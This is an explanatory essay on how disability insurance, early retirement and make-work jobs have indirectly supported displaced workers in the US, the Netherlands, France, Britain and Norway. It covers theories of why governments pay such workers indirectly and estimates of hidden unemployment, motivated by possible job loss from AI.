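# Disability insurance, early retirement and make-work jobs as indirect support for workers displaced by AI

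## What counts as a covert redistribution channel

A covert redistribution channel is a programme that supports displaced workers in practice but has a different official purpose. Displaced workers are people who lose a job because the work has gone, not because of their own conduct. Rich countries insure workers against unemployment, but many people who lose their jobs end up living on other sources of income. Disability insurance, early retirement pensions and public job schemes have all supported displaced workers. This support is redistribution because taxpayers and contributors fund it.

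A 57-year-old machinist loses his job when his factory closes. He finished high school, his skills do not transfer to other trades, and a bad back limits him to light work. In the United States, he has a good chance of getting a disability benefit. When medical evidence alone does not settle a claim, officials use the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404—Medical-Vocational Guidelines*, a set of tables known as the vocational grid. The tables combine a claimant's remaining strength with age, schooling and past work. Under them, a claimant with the machinist's back, schooling and work history is "disabled" from the age of 55 but "not disabled" at 54.

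In France in 2006, a 57-year-old machinist who had lost his job might have asked the job centre to excuse him from looking for work, which would have let him keep his benefit but taken him off the register of jobseekers. At the end of that year, Dares (2008), the statistics office of the French labour ministry, counted 52,600 people aged 57 who drew benefits under this exemption and 39,700 registered jobseekers of the same age. Among 59-year-olds, the figures were 100,500 and 11,000. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 58341*, a deputy's written question to the labour minister, benefit recipients could claim the exemption at 57 and a half, or at 55 with 160 quarters of pension contributions, until a law of August 2008 raised the age in steps to 60 and phased the exemption out. If the machinist had lost his job at 57 in 2011, he would have stayed an ordinary jobseeker.

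A displaced older worker with a bad back could be classed as disabled, retired or employed, depending on which programme supported him. In the Netherlands of the 1980s, his employer would have had good reason to steer him towards disability insurance, because a disability award avoided severance pay, which could reach three to four years' salary for an older worker (Koning and Lindeboom 2015, *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands*). Elsewhere in Europe, an early retirement scheme for a shrinking industry would have made him a pensioner. In the United States in 1938, the Works Progress Administration, the largest New Deal job agency, might have hired him, and today's definitions would count him as employed.

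### Three tests

A program counts as a covert redistribution channel if its official purpose differs from its function, its cost appears under a budget heading other than unemployment, and its recipients are no longer counted as unemployed.

Dutch disability insurance officially insured workers against earnings lost through illness or injury. Koning and Lindeboom conclude that in practice it became a long-term programme for people who were hard to employ, including many without substantial health problems.

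Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), the US scheme for insured workers, clearly meets the budget test. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* (2026) describes a separate trust fund, which receives 1.8 percentage points of the 12.4 percent Social Security payroll tax and had costs of $161 billion in 2025. Any of that money that supports people like the machinist appears in the accounts as disability spending.

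The unemployment count depends on what people do, not on which benefit they draw. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, an unemployed person has no job, is available for work and has actively looked for it in the past four weeks (people on temporary layoff need not look). Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. Everyone else is outside the labour force. So a machinist on a disability benefit who has stopped looking for work does not raise the unemployment rate, and neither does one with a public job. The Bureau's wider measures add people who want work but have stopped looking, though they leave out anyone who has not looked in the past year, or since their last job ended if that was more recent.

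Real programmes often pass some tests and fail others. The French exemption removed people from the count, but unemployment insurance still paid 58 percent of those who drew benefits under it, so much of the cost stayed where one would expect it. An early retirement scheme fails the purpose test if industrial restructuring is the reason given in its statute, and so does a jobs programme that a government announces as relief for the unemployed. These partial cases still belong to the subject because they take in the same people.

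A programme can be a covert redistribution channel whether or not anyone planned it that way. The Social Security Administration (2024) says the purpose of the vocational grid, which dates from 1979, is to make decisions more consistent. The grid's age threshold of 55 can still help redundant machinists, even if nobody intended it to. Several theories address why governments might prefer to disguise such support, but "covert" also includes support that nobody set out to disguise.

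Critics sometimes accuse governments of using such schemes to conceal unemployment. In 2006 the French deputy Anne-Marie Comparini complained that job centres were sending people a standard letter around their 55th birthday offering the exemption, and that those who signed were no longer counted in the unemployment rate. In the reply printed with her complaint in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 86114*, the minister denied any wish to lower the figure and cited the great difficulty older people had in finding work. The omission was already public, since Dares (2003) had reported that 380,000 unemployed people over 55 held the exemption at the end of 2002 and that the official count of jobseekers excluded them.

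The growth of incapacity benefits, Britain's form of disability insurance, is better described as unnoticed than covert. The number of people out of work on these benefits rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. The government published the numbers throughout, but Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues (2022) call them "largely invisible" in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*.

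In Norway, a doctor must certify that ill health is the main reason a claimant cannot work, but the law then expressly allows officials to consider the claimant's chances of finding a job, as Bratsberg, Fevang and Røed (2013) point out in *Job loss and disability insurance*. They write of a "gray area" between unemployment and disability, and Norway tolerates this overlap openly.

### The three programmes

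Disability insurance (DI) pays benefits to people whose health limits their ability to work. In the United States, workers apply for it themselves, usually after leaving their jobs. They need a work record covering roughly a quarter of their adult life, including five of the ten years before the disability began, though the terms are easier for younger workers. The impairment must last at least a year or end in death, and it must prevent substantial work, which in 2026 means earning more than $1,690 a month for most people. Officials consider the applicant's age, education and experience, and ask whether suitable work exists in significant numbers in the national economy, so on paper a lack of local vacancies is not grounds for an award. Benefits stop when the recipient dies, recovers, returns to work or reaches full retirement age and moves to a retirement benefit. Most people who leave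 DI do so because they reach that age.

In the Netherlands, an employee first spends two years on sick leave at the employer's expense, and a public agency then assesses the loss of earning capacity. If the loss is at least 35 percent, the agency can award a partial benefit, whereas SSDI pays nothing for partial disability. The Netherlands also uses experience rating, which charges employers higher premiums when more of their workers enter the benefit. Norway had no such charge in the years Bratsberg and colleagues studied, and a firm with surplus staff could gain when one of them moved onto a disability pension at public expense.

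Early retirement usually begins when a firm or industry sheds jobs. Eurostat's *Glossary:Early retirement* (2022) separates pensions "for labour market reasons", which go to people below the normal pension age who are unemployed or whose industry is restructuring, from pensions for a reduced capacity to work. Neither group has to look for a job. Eligibility for the labour market kind depends largely on age and contribution record rather than on a medical examination, as in disability insurance, so officials have less to judge. Depending on the country, a pension fund, the unemployment fund or the state pays for it. Recipients leave the scheme when their ordinary old-age pension starts. Benefits can be modest. Of the French recipients exempt from job search at the end of 2006, three quarters received less than €1,050 a month.

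Direct job creation provides work as well as income, through publicly funded jobs set up mainly to employ people who would otherwise be out of work. Critics call it make-work when they think the output matters little. Unemployed people apply or a welfare office refers them, a public agency decides whom to hire, and the government pays the wages. Workers leave when they find another job or when the funding ends. These programmes can be large. The Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026).

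### Inflow, stock and length of stay

The number of people who start a benefit in a year is its inflow. The number on it at any one time is its stock. Suppose that 100,000 people enter every year and each stays for 12 years. The stock is 100,000 after one year, 600,000 after six and 1.2 million after twelve. From then on one group leaves as another arrives, and growth stops:

stock = yearly inflow × average years on the benefit = 100,000 × 12 = 1.2 million

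If the government then halves the inflow, 50,000 people enter each year while 100,000 leave. After five years there are still 950,000 recipients, and the number takes the full twelve years to settle at 600,000. A reform that immediately reduces new entries can therefore look like a failure for most of a decade if judged by the total number of recipients.

Dutch figures fit the arithmetic well. Between 1996 and 2001, 1.1 to 1.4 percent of insured workers started disability benefits each year and about 11 percent of recipients left, which implies an average stay of roughly nine years. Those rates would keep 10 to 13 percent of the insured on benefits, and the actual share in 2001 was 11 percent. By 2012 the inflow had fallen to about 0.5 percent, which would keep only about 4.5 percent on benefits in the long run, but the actual share was still 7.2 percent.

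Length of stay depends heavily on age at entry. About 125,000 people entered the French exemption with a benefit in 2006, more than in the invented example, but the stock was only about 410,000 because people stayed little more than three years on average. If the American machinist enters SSDI at 57 and remains until 67, he draws benefits for ten years, compared with thirty for someone who enters at 37 and stays until the same age.

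Economists use "award rate" to mean either the share of applicants who receive a benefit or the share of insured people who start receiving one in a given year. The Dutch rates above are shares of insured people.

### Benefits, screening and work

The replacement rate is a benefit as a share of the recipient's former wage. Dutch disability insurance replaced 70 percent, and collective agreements often raised that to 80 or 90 percent in the first years. Dutch unemployment insurance also paid 70 percent, but only for a limited time and with a duty to look for work, so disability was the better option despite the equal basic rates. In Norway, a worker could draw full pay for up to a year of sickness and then about 66 percent. In the United States, the average SSDI payment to a disabled worker was $1,633 a month in January 2026. The replacement rate doesn't include Medicare, the public health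 insurance that most SSDI recipients qualify for after two years.

Screening means the medical, vocational and procedural checks that decide who gets in. Screeners can wrongly refuse people who cannot work or wrongly admit people who can, and for a given quality of evidence, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Koning and Lindeboom argue that when coverage is broad, as in the Netherlands, officials are likely to prioritise avoiding wrongful refusals. Back problems are hard to assess because pain is difficult to verify, and they are also common. Musculoskeletal disorders are the largest diagnostic group among SSDI recipients aged 50 and over, who make up about 80 percent of disabled workers on the programme.

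Crowd-out is the work or earnings that people give up because they receive a benefit. Hidden unemployment is the number of people on a disability or retirement benefit who would be working if suitable jobs existed. The two are easy to confuse, but in a town that has lost its only large employer, hidden unemployment may be high while crowd-out is low, because taking the benefit away would not create any jobs. Where employers are short of staff, the same benefit may keep people from taking jobs they could get.

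Hidden unemployment is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe whether a recipient would be working in a better economy. Beatty and colleagues compare incapacity claims in each British district with those in prosperous parts of southern England, adjust for differences in health, and treat the excess claims as hidden unemployment. They estimate that 790,000 of the 2.57 million incapacity claimants in early 2022 were hidden unemployed. They insist that the claims are not fraudulent and that the illnesses are real. Many of these people could hold a job, they argue, but employers would rather hire somebody healthier. For the Netherlands, Koning and Lindeboom cite one estimate of 33 to 51 percent of disability recipients in the 1980s and another of about a quarter of new entrants between 1993 and 2002. The periods and methods differ too much to show a trend, but the hidden unemployed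 are a large group in all of these estimates and a minority in most.

When a government opens, closes or cuts a benefit, some people switch between benefits, which economists call programme substitution. Researchers at the Finnish Centre for Pensions found that the share of Europeans aged 55 to 64 in early retirement has clearly fallen, while in some countries the share who are long-term unemployed, or inactive because of sickness or disability, has risen. Substitution would produce this pattern, but national totals cannot show whether the same people moved.

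### Why the question has returned

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in such programmes because it might remove jobs permanently. The AI company Anthropic concedes in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, retraining and job matching may fail to restore full employment. Dynan and colleagues list public jobs and earlier retirement among the possible responses to permanent displacement. In their most severe scenario, AI raises the US unemployment rate by 2 percentage points over three decades and lowers the labour force participation rate by 4 points. Most of the people without work in that scenario would therefore be counted as outside the labour force, as recipients of disability and early retirement benefits who are not looking for a job already are.

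## Why governments pay displaced workers indirectly

Paying displaced workers cash for as long as they are out of work seems cheaper than supporting them through disability insurance or public jobs, because nobody would have to prove an illness or do work of little use to get the money. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why governments use the indirect routes anyway. They disagree about whether politicians mean to hide the support, and about whether the indirect routes waste money at all.

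### Disguise

Voters might punish a government that openly favoured one group. Economists of the Chicago school argue that competition for votes leads politicians to help favoured groups in the cheapest way. Those of the Virginia school argue that voters know too little for that, so politicians choose wasteful methods that are easier to hide. *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995) shows that the Virginia view can hold even if voters are fully rational, as long as they are unsure both whether a policy is needed and whether the politician behind it serves the public or a special interest.

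In an example with invented numbers, a steel region loses 1,000 jobs. The government can pay the workers $20 million in cash, or it can relax the medical test for disability benefits. The relaxed test also brings the steelworkers $20 million, but it costs taxpayers $30 million, because officials have more claims to assess and some people elsewhere stop working. Relaxing the test is worth the money to the country as a whole if the old test wrongly refuses many sick people. Otherwise, cash would give the steelworkers the same amount at a lower cost to taxpayers.

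Voters think there is a 40 percent chance that the old test is too strict. They also think there is a 70 percent chance that the government is public-spirited and a 30 percent chance that it favours the steelworkers. A public-spirited government relaxes the test only if it is too strict, while a government that favours the steelworkers relaxes it either way.

Out of 100 such governments, 70 are public-spirited, and 28 of those find that the test is too strict and relax it. The 30 that are not public-spirited all relax it. So when voters see a government relax the test, there is a 28 in 58 chance, or 48 percent, that it is public-spirited. If they give the opposition only a 40 percent chance of being public-spirited, they re-elect the government. Had it paid the steelworkers in cash, voters would have removed it, because in this example no public-spirited government does that.

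In 18 of the 58 cases the old test was sound, and taxpayers spent $10 million more than necessary. Voters know this can happen and still do better by keeping the government. The disguise fails once they put the chance that the old test is too strict below about 29 percent, because a government that relaxes it then looks like a worse choice than the opposition.

The theory therefore predicts that governments will hide transfers in programmes where it is hard to check whether payments serve their stated purpose. Disability benefits for back pain would hide a transfer better than benefits for lost limbs. The theory also predicts that good public evidence about recipients' health would make the practice less common.

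Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, raise two objections to the idea that politicians disguise transfers as useful policies. First, only a policy that is sometimes a good idea can serve as a disguise, which rules out many wasteful policies, though not disability insurance. Second, a politician who subsidised crops because the country needed more food could prove it by taxing away the farmers' gains, so one who let them keep the money would look suspicious. This objection is weaker for disability insurance, because even an honest government would not tax back the benefits, since that would defeat the purpose of insuring sick people.

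### Keeping a group intact

Acemoglu and Robinson's own explanation assumes that no government can bind its successors to keep paying a group, and that a larger group has more political power, at least up to a point. It doesn't require voters to be uninformed.

The main example is farming. Suppose farmers produce less than factory workers but have enough votes to tax them. The farmers could take the money as a fixed payment to everyone who already farms, or as a subsidy that raises crop prices. The fixed payment has the advantage that newcomers get no share of it, but if young people all choose factory work, there will soon be too few farmers to defend it. The subsidy rewards newcomers too, so it draws some of them into farming and keeps the farm vote large.

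Recruits are worth paying for only if they add enough power. If it costs $50,000 to persuade one young person to farm instead of working in a factory, 1,000 existing farmers pay $50 each. They gain if the extra farmer raises each one's future payments by more than $50 in today's money. Everyone could be better off if the young person went to the factory and the farmers still got their payments, but nobody can credibly promise the farmers those payments.

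The model predicts this kind of waste only when a group's power is uncertain. A group with too few votes gets nothing, and one that is sure to stay in control takes cash instead. Groups such as declining industries fall in between, and Acemoglu and Robinson say they tend to receive the most distorting support. They also point to a 1995 French law that aimed to set up 15,000 young farmers a year. They concede that evidence linking a group's size to its power does not show which causes the other.

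They apply the same reasoning to unions. If a union needs a minimum number of members to bargain effectively, layoffs at loss-making firms threaten its strength even if the dismissed workers find other jobs. The union then has a reason to demand rules that make dismissal expensive, even though giving the dismissed workers cash would cost the economy less.

The model fits public jobs and job protection much better than pensions. Disability and early retirement benefits pay people to leave an industry, whereas a group trying to preserve its size would ask for wage subsidies or a ban on layoffs. The model could still apply to these benefits if retired workers kept voting with their old union, or if recipients became a political group of their own. One could check this by comparing what shrinking unions ask for with what large, secure ones ask for.

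Robinson and Verdier argue in *The Political Economy of Clientelism* that public jobs give supporters a reason to stay loyal because a politician can later take the jobs away. Disability awards are harder to withdraw, so they give politicians less leverage over recipients.

Governments may also favor indirect support because it is hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Robinson mention an older idea that governments choose wasteful methods for this reason. They note that in the United States, tariffs last until Congress repeals them, while appropriations expire. SSDI pays from its own trust fund and, like a tariff, does not need a new vote every year.

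### Avoiding blame

Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argues that cutting benefits is politically very different from granting them. Politicians claim credit for new benefits. When they cut benefits, the losses fall on a particular group, who notice and organise, while the gains are spread thinly across taxpayers. People also react more strongly to losses than to gains. By the time governments want to make cuts, the programmes have also given rise to groups that defend them, such as the American Association of Retired Persons, which had 28 million members by the late 1980s.

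Politicians who want cuts therefore try to make the effects hard to notice or trace to anyone. An Independent Institute review of Pierson's earlier book on Reagan and Thatcher describes how both governments obscured and delayed losses, tightened eligibility for some recipients but not others, and protected those with the most public support.

Pierson's argument about benefit cuts also applies to layoffs. A government that closes a state-owned coal mine imposes a heavy loss on a small group of people who know whom to blame. An early pension compensates them. Disability insurance can also make the government's responsibility less visible, because it replaces one mass layoff with thousands of individual medical decisions that no minister has to sign.

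Blame avoidance only partly explains why governments support displaced workers indirectly. Governments get credit for new benefits, so Pierson's account implies that they should want everyone to know about this support. Blame avoidance explains quiet support only when the government could be blamed for something, such as high unemployment or a closure it ordered. It better explains why governments leave these programmes alone once they exist. If the theory is right, officials should admit more displaced workers under existing rules when unemployment is politically damaging, and cuts should fall mainly on future claimants.

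The political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for government support that people do not recognise as such, such as tax breaks for mortgages. Disability and early retirement benefits fit this description only partly, because recipients know they are receiving a public benefit. But other voters may not see how often a lost job led to the claim.

Jensen and colleagues point out that Pierson's theory takes a bleak view of voters. It assumes that they protect their own benefits, know little about politics and distrust change for no good reason. *Three Routes to Pension Reform* (2010) disputes the sharp break between the eras of expansion and cuts, arguing that class politics and politicians' efforts to win credit continued during the cuts. If so, governments may sometimes have supported displaced workers because unions and their voters demanded it, and been happy to say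 so.

### Tagging

Governments may also use age and impairment simply because they are easy ways to identify people with poor prospects. George Akerlof made the general case for this in 1978 in *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax*. A government tags a group when it uses a visible characteristic, such as age, to identify people who are needy on average and treats them more generously than everyone else. Akerlof compared this with a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes under one set of rules for all.

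Suppose that 10 people in a population of 100 cannot earn anything and the other 90 earn $40,000 each. The government wants nobody to have less than $12,000. If it cannot tell who is unable to earn, it must offer $12,000 to all 100 people, which costs $1.2 million, or a third of all earnings. If it can identify the 10, it pays only them, which costs $120,000, or a thirtieth of all earnings.

Each worker ends up $1,333 poorer under either scheme. Under the universal one, he pays $13,333 in tax and gets $12,000 back. But he loses 33 cents of every extra dollar he earns under the universal scheme, and about 3 cents under the tagged one. So tagging can pay needy people well without discouraging everyone else from working.

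The example assumes, as Akerlof's model does, that nobody who can earn gets the tag by mistake. Age is hard to fake, but it is a crude guide to someone's prospects. A bad back is a better guide but is harder to verify. The US vocational grid is a fairly elaborate tag that uses both, among other things. Akerlof grants that a negative income tax treats people with similar incomes alike and is cheap to run. Tagging gives up some of that equal treatment. Under the grid, for example, a machinist who is ineligible at 54 becomes eligible at 55.

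A tag can also lose political support. *Does more for the poor mean less for the poor?*, which extends Akerlof's model, questions whether targeting is politically viable. People who never expect to qualify have little reason to vote for a generous benefit. Disability and old age probably lose less support than most tags, since almost any voter might one day qualify.

Tagging can justify disability benefits for people who are not severely ill only if those people are badly off for other reasons. In *Beyond Health*, Deshpande and Lockwood (2022) tested this for SSDI and Supplemental Security Income, the US programme for disabled people with little income and few assets, by comparing recipients with more and less severe health conditions. In the administrative records, they counted people who had won their benefit on appeal as having less severe conditions. Before joining the programmes, these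 people were 40 percent more likely than the more severe group to have gone through a mass layoff, 23 percent more likely to have faced eviction and 19 percent more likely to have faced foreclosure. Some of the evictions and foreclosures may have happened because applicants have little income while they wait for an appeal, but the wait can't explain the layoffs.

Deshpande and Lockwood then estimated what the benefits are worth. They counted a dollar as more valuable to someone who can afford very little, and subtracted the loss from recipients working less. On their main assumptions, benefits for the less severe group are worth $7,700 more per recipient each year than a tax cut of the same cost. For the more severe group the figure is $9,900. About half of the programmes' total value comes from insuring people against risks other than ill health. The benefits look so valuable partly because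 recipients would not earn much without them. They cite an estimate by Maestas, Mullen and Strand that SSDI reduces labour force participation among borderline applicants by 28 percentage points, but that these applicants would earn only $6,000 to $9,000 a year without it.

These figures depend on the rest of the American safety net. Better unemployment insurance would make disability benefits less valuable, as would wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to worse jobs. The figures also depend heavily on who applies. Deshpande and Lockwood estimate that a programme with similar rules would be worth less than it cost if people in trouble were not more likely to apply. Most of the targeting therefore comes from people's own decisions to apply, and the government need not have planned it.

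Tagging predicts that recipients in fairly good health will have unusually poor prospects, as they do in the American data. It also predicts fewer disability claims when other insurance improves. Neither prediction is evidence of what lawmakers intended, because a programme can serve a purpose its designers never considered.

### A bill for the common fund

The remaining explanation is that when a firm cuts jobs, employers, unions and ministers may each prefer that a shared fund pay to support the workers, even though this leaves the fund's contributors worse off. The explanation holds only if a firm's contributions depend little on how many of its own workers claim, and if the three parties have some influence over who qualifies for benefits.

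Suppose 1,000 firms of equal size finance a disability fund. A firm that dismisses an older worker owes him €120,000 in severance pay. If he goes onto disability insurance instead, the firm owes him nothing and the fund pays him €200,000 over the following years. The firm's share of that is €200. Every firm gains by choosing disability insurance for its own worker, but if all 1,000 do it once, each pays €200,000 instead of €120,000.

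The worker is better off, so he has little reason to object. His union can protect younger members by letting older ones leave on good terms. The labour minister gets a quieter closure and fewer people on the unemployment register, and another ministry may bear the cost. Dutch employers in the 1980s had a similar incentive.

The worker receives the extra €80,000 per firm, so the money itself is not wasted. The waste is the work he would have done if the firm had been required to pay the full cost of letting him go. If he could not have found or kept any job, there may be no waste.

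Experience rating, which charges employers according to their workers' claims, offers a direct test of whether employers shift the cost of layoffs onto the disability fund. A firm that had to pay the fund €200,000 for each worker it sent there would choose severance pay or keep the worker on. A large fall in new claims after such a reform would suggest that employers had been shifting costs, since the number should hardly change if they had little influence over claims. A fall would not prove that the workers had been healthy, however, because employers can also reduce claims by preventing injuries or by refusing to hire people who seem likely to become ill.

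### Intent, waste and evidence

The explanations have quite different implications for how harshly to judge the programmes.

| Explanation | Does someone mean to hide the support? | Does it waste money compared with open cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Yes, the politician | Yes, when the stated purpose is only a pretext |
| Keeping a group intact | No, the group only wants to keep its power | Yes, it holds people in less productive work |
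| Avoiding blame | Usually, or at least to keep it quiet | Not necessarily |
| Tagging | No | No, if the tag is accurate enough |
| A bill for the common fund | No, each party is cutting its own costs | Yes, when people who could have worked leave |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same programme. Voters may support disability insurance because disability is a good tag for need, while employers use it to save on severance pay and ministers benefit from lower unemployment figures. The total number of recipients is therefore a poor guide to which explanations apply, since a rise after factory closures fits tagging, cost-shifting and disguise equally well.

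A more useful test is who enters these programs. Tagging predicts that recipients will have the worst job prospects. Cost-shifting predicts that they will be the people whose departure saves the employer most, such as long-serving staff with large severance rights. These groups overlap, but a well-paid engineer with good prospects elsewhere would belong only to the second.

If governments relied on disguising this support, publishing the facts should have put them under pressure to stop it. British governments published the number of people on incapacity benefits throughout the years when it tripled. This is some evidence against disguise, but it is not decisive, because few voters read benefit statistics and the total does not show how many recipients would have had jobs in a stronger economy.

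Deshpande and Lockwood's results make it hard to dismiss American disability benefits for less severely ill people as waste, but they are equally consistent with a deliberate policy and an accident. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as cabinet papers, instructions to benefit offices, or changes in admissions just before elections.

### Is "covert" a fair word?

There are good reasons to avoid the word. Deshpande and Lockwood note that American rules explicitly consider some factors other than health, so an award to someone without a severe condition is not necessarily a mistake. Norwegian law also lets officials consider a claimant's chances of finding a job. These governments can hardly be hiding a practice that they have written into law. The word may also make recipients sound dishonest, when many of them are ill and have followed the rules. The 2021 research summary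 of Deshpande and Lockwood's work calls the role of US disability programmes in insuring people against other misfortunes "incidental", which doesn't imply wrongdoing.

One argument for calling this support indirect is that published rules do not always shape how the public understands a programme. Many people in the American debate see any payment to someone without a severe illness as a sign that disability insurance has gone wrong. They have not agreed to insure workers against layoffs, whatever the regulations allow. Some might object even if they knew that the money did a lot of good, because they believe that disability benefits should go only to the disabled. Deshpande and Lockwood calculate that benefits for people with less severe conditions would still be worth paying if each dollar were valued up to about 35 percent less to account for this objection.

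It is therefore fair to call a programme "covert" if the word means only that its official purpose differs from what it does. Accusing a government of covert support requires evidence that someone wanted to conceal it. The letters that French job centres sent to people around their 55th birthday show that officials steered older jobseekers off the register, but not why. The minister's explanation was convenient, but it was also true that older people had great difficulty finding work.

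## How job loss becomes a disability claim

Few people go straight from a layoff to a disability benefit. Most first spend months or years on sick pay, unemployment benefit or savings, and some recover or find work in that time. Employers often started the process in the Netherlands in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas in the United States the worker has to start it.

### A Dutch claim in 1980

When the Netherlands introduced disability insurance in 1967, it expected 20,000 recipients. By 1985 there were 764,000, as de Vos, Kapteyn and Kalwij report in *Disability Insurance and Labor Market Exit Routes of Older Workers* (2012). According to Koning and Lindeboom, the share of insured workers receiving a disability benefit rose from about 4 percent in the late 1960s to about 12 percent in the mid-1980s. It stayed near that level until the start of the 21st century.

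Suppose the 57-year-old machinist with the bad back had worked in a Dutch factory that wanted to cut staff in 1980. He could have reported sick and drawn sick pay for a year, financed by his industry's insurance fund. If he still could not go back to work, he could then have claimed a disability benefit. Every employee had this insurance from the first day of a job, and it covered any illness or injury, whether or not work had caused it.

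An assessor estimated how much earning capacity a claimant had lost. A loss of 15 percent was enough for a partial benefit and a loss of 80 percent for a full one. Until 1987, assessors also considered the labour market, which let unemployed people into the scheme, as Koning and van Vuuren point out in *Disability Insurance and Unemployment Insurance As Substitute Pathways* (2006). A partly disabled man with no job could therefore get the full benefit, which in 1980 paid 80 percent of his former wage and could last until he turned 65.

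Unemployment insurance was time-limited and required him to look for work. When it ran out, he would have moved to social assistance, which depended on his savings and his wife's income and paid no more than the minimum wage. De Vos and colleagues add that disability insurance was also more respectable than unemployment insurance. Later cuts did little to reduce the advantage of disability insurance. When the government lowered the disability benefit rate to 70 percent in 1985, it also lowered the unemployment benefit rate. When it cut disability benefits again in 1993, unions and employers made up most of the difference through private top-ups.

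The machinist's employer also did better from a disability claim than from a dismissal. The usual severance payment was one month's salary for each year of service, so dismissing a man with 30 years at the factory would have cost two and a half years' pay. The employer also needed permission for a dismissal from a court or an employment office. If the machinist reported sick instead, the firm avoided both. Until 1996 his sick pay and disability benefit cost the firm nothing extra, because all the firms in the fund shared the bill. The only risk was that the assessor might reject his claim at the end of the year.

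De Vos and colleagues call disability insurance the "path of least resistance" for Dutch employers shedding staff when unemployment rose in the mid-1970s. Koning and Lindeboom cite the economist Philip de Jong's conclusion that the scheme helped the Netherlands move from industry to services by making mass layoffs easier in declining sectors. Another Dutch study found that a quarter of the workers who left for disability insurance were not replaced. A firm that loses a machinist to illness normally needs another machinist, so many of the departures that went unfilled were probably layoffs.

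Worse health does not seem to explain the growth. Death rates among Dutch men of 60 were about the same in 1980 as in 1960, then fell steadily while the number of recipients kept rising. The share of men aged 45 to 64 who described their health as good also rose between 1983 and 1995. Death rates are a poor guide to back pain or depression, but neither is likely to have increased enough to triple the share of workers on disability benefits in under twenty years.

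### Counting the hidden unemployed

Dutch economists have tried since the 1980s to work out how many disability benefit recipients were really unemployed. Their estimates range from about a tenth to a half.

| Study | Evidence | Years | Hidden unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarts and de Jong | Medical information on recipients | 1980 | 33 to 51 percent of recipients |
| Westerhout | National totals | 1973–1992 | About half of recipients |
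| Hassink and colleagues | Survey of employers | 1988–1990 | About 10 percent |
| Koning and van Vuuren, smaller sample | Labour inspectorate records | 1993–2002 | About 25 percent of new entrants |
| Koning and van Vuuren, larger sample | Benefit agency records | 1994–2003 | 11 percent of new entrants |

Some of the studies count all current recipients, and others count only the people who joined that year. The total responds slowly to reform, so in the early 1990s it could still include people who had entered before 1987, because assessors considered job prospects until then.

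The larger of Koning and van Vuuren's samples comes from a companion paper, *Hidden Unemployment in Disability Insurance in the Netherlands* (2006). They had no medical records, so in both papers they looked for signs of layoffs in the disability figures. They reasoned that a firm's wages affect how many people it wants to dismiss but, after accounting for other differences between firms and workers, should not directly affect how many fall ill. If more people enter disability insurance from firms whose wages make layoffs likely, the extra entrants are probably people the firms wanted to dismiss. In the companion paper they used the growth of the firm's industry in the same way.

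This method could overstate hidden unemployment. If a slump in an industry makes workers ill, for example through stress, the method counts them as laid off when they are sick. It could also understate hidden unemployment, because a firm may use disability insurance to get rid of one difficult employee when neither its wages nor the state of its industry suggests layoffs.

The two estimates of the share of disability entries that were hidden layoffs, 25 and 11 percent, differ mainly because the ratio of unemployment to disability entries differed between the two datasets. In the labour inspectorate's sample, an average firm with 1,000 workers sent 34 of them to unemployment insurance each year and 4 to disability insurance. Koning and van Vuuren estimate that 3 percent of all dismissals went through disability insurance, which is about one person in this firm, or a quarter of its disability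 entries. In the benefit agency's records, the corresponding share of dismissals was almost the same, at 2.6 percent, but there were only about four unemployment entries for each disability entry, rather than eight or nine, so hidden layoffs made up a much smaller part of the disability total. The 25 percent estimate is also less precise, because it rests on about 10,000 yearly observations of firms, compared with about 246,000 for the 11 percent estimate.

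The 11 percent is an average over years that differed widely. Koning and van Vuuren's year-by-year estimates put hidden unemployment at 38 percent of new disability entries in 1994 and only about 3 percent by the end of the period. They attribute the fall to reforms that made employers pay for claims and tightened the checks on applicants. The 1994 figure fits well with the 33 to 51 percent that Aarts and de Jong found for 1980. The studies therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Hidden unemployment probably made up a third or more of the Dutch scheme in the 1980s and a small part of new entries by the early 2000s.

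### An American claim

The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) sets out the five steps of an American claim. A Social Security office first checks that the machinist earns no more than the monthly limit. A state agency then decides whether his impairment is severe and lasting enough. Next, it compares his condition with an official list of impairments that the government considers serious enough to stop anyone from working. If his back condition matches one, he gets the benefit regardless of his age or schooling.

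If it does not match, the agency works out the most he can still do in a full working week. Suppose it finds him fit for light work, which means lifting up to 20 pounds now and then and up to 10 pounds often. It then asks whether he could still do any job he has held in the past five years (before June 2024, it looked back fifteen years). If he could, the agency finds him not disabled, even if that kind of job has almost disappeared from the country.

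This rule makes it harder for people who have lost desk jobs to qualify. The government's dictionary of occupations, last updated in 1991, classifies an administrative clerk's work as light. A 57-year-old clerk with the same back problem as the machinist could still do her old job, so the agency would deny her claim even if no employer hired clerks any more. The machinist gets past this step only if his old job required heavier lifting than his back now allows.

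The final step is the vocational grid, the set of tables under which the machinist is disabled at 55 but not at 54. Sedentary, light and medium work each have their own table. Under the sedentary table, a person aged 55 or older who did not finish high school and has only done unskilled jobs is disabled. Someone of the same age and education who has skills another employer could use is not. An unskilled worker of 40 is not disabled either, even if he cannot read. Most claimants do not fit any row exactly, and for them officials use the tables as guidance.

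The grid is based on an estimate that there are about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, or 1,600 if light ones are included. These numbers come from a 1966 government publication and do not fall when a factory closes or an occupation dies out. The grid therefore helps displaced workers only indirectly, by favouring people who tend to have trouble finding another job, whether or not they have lost one.

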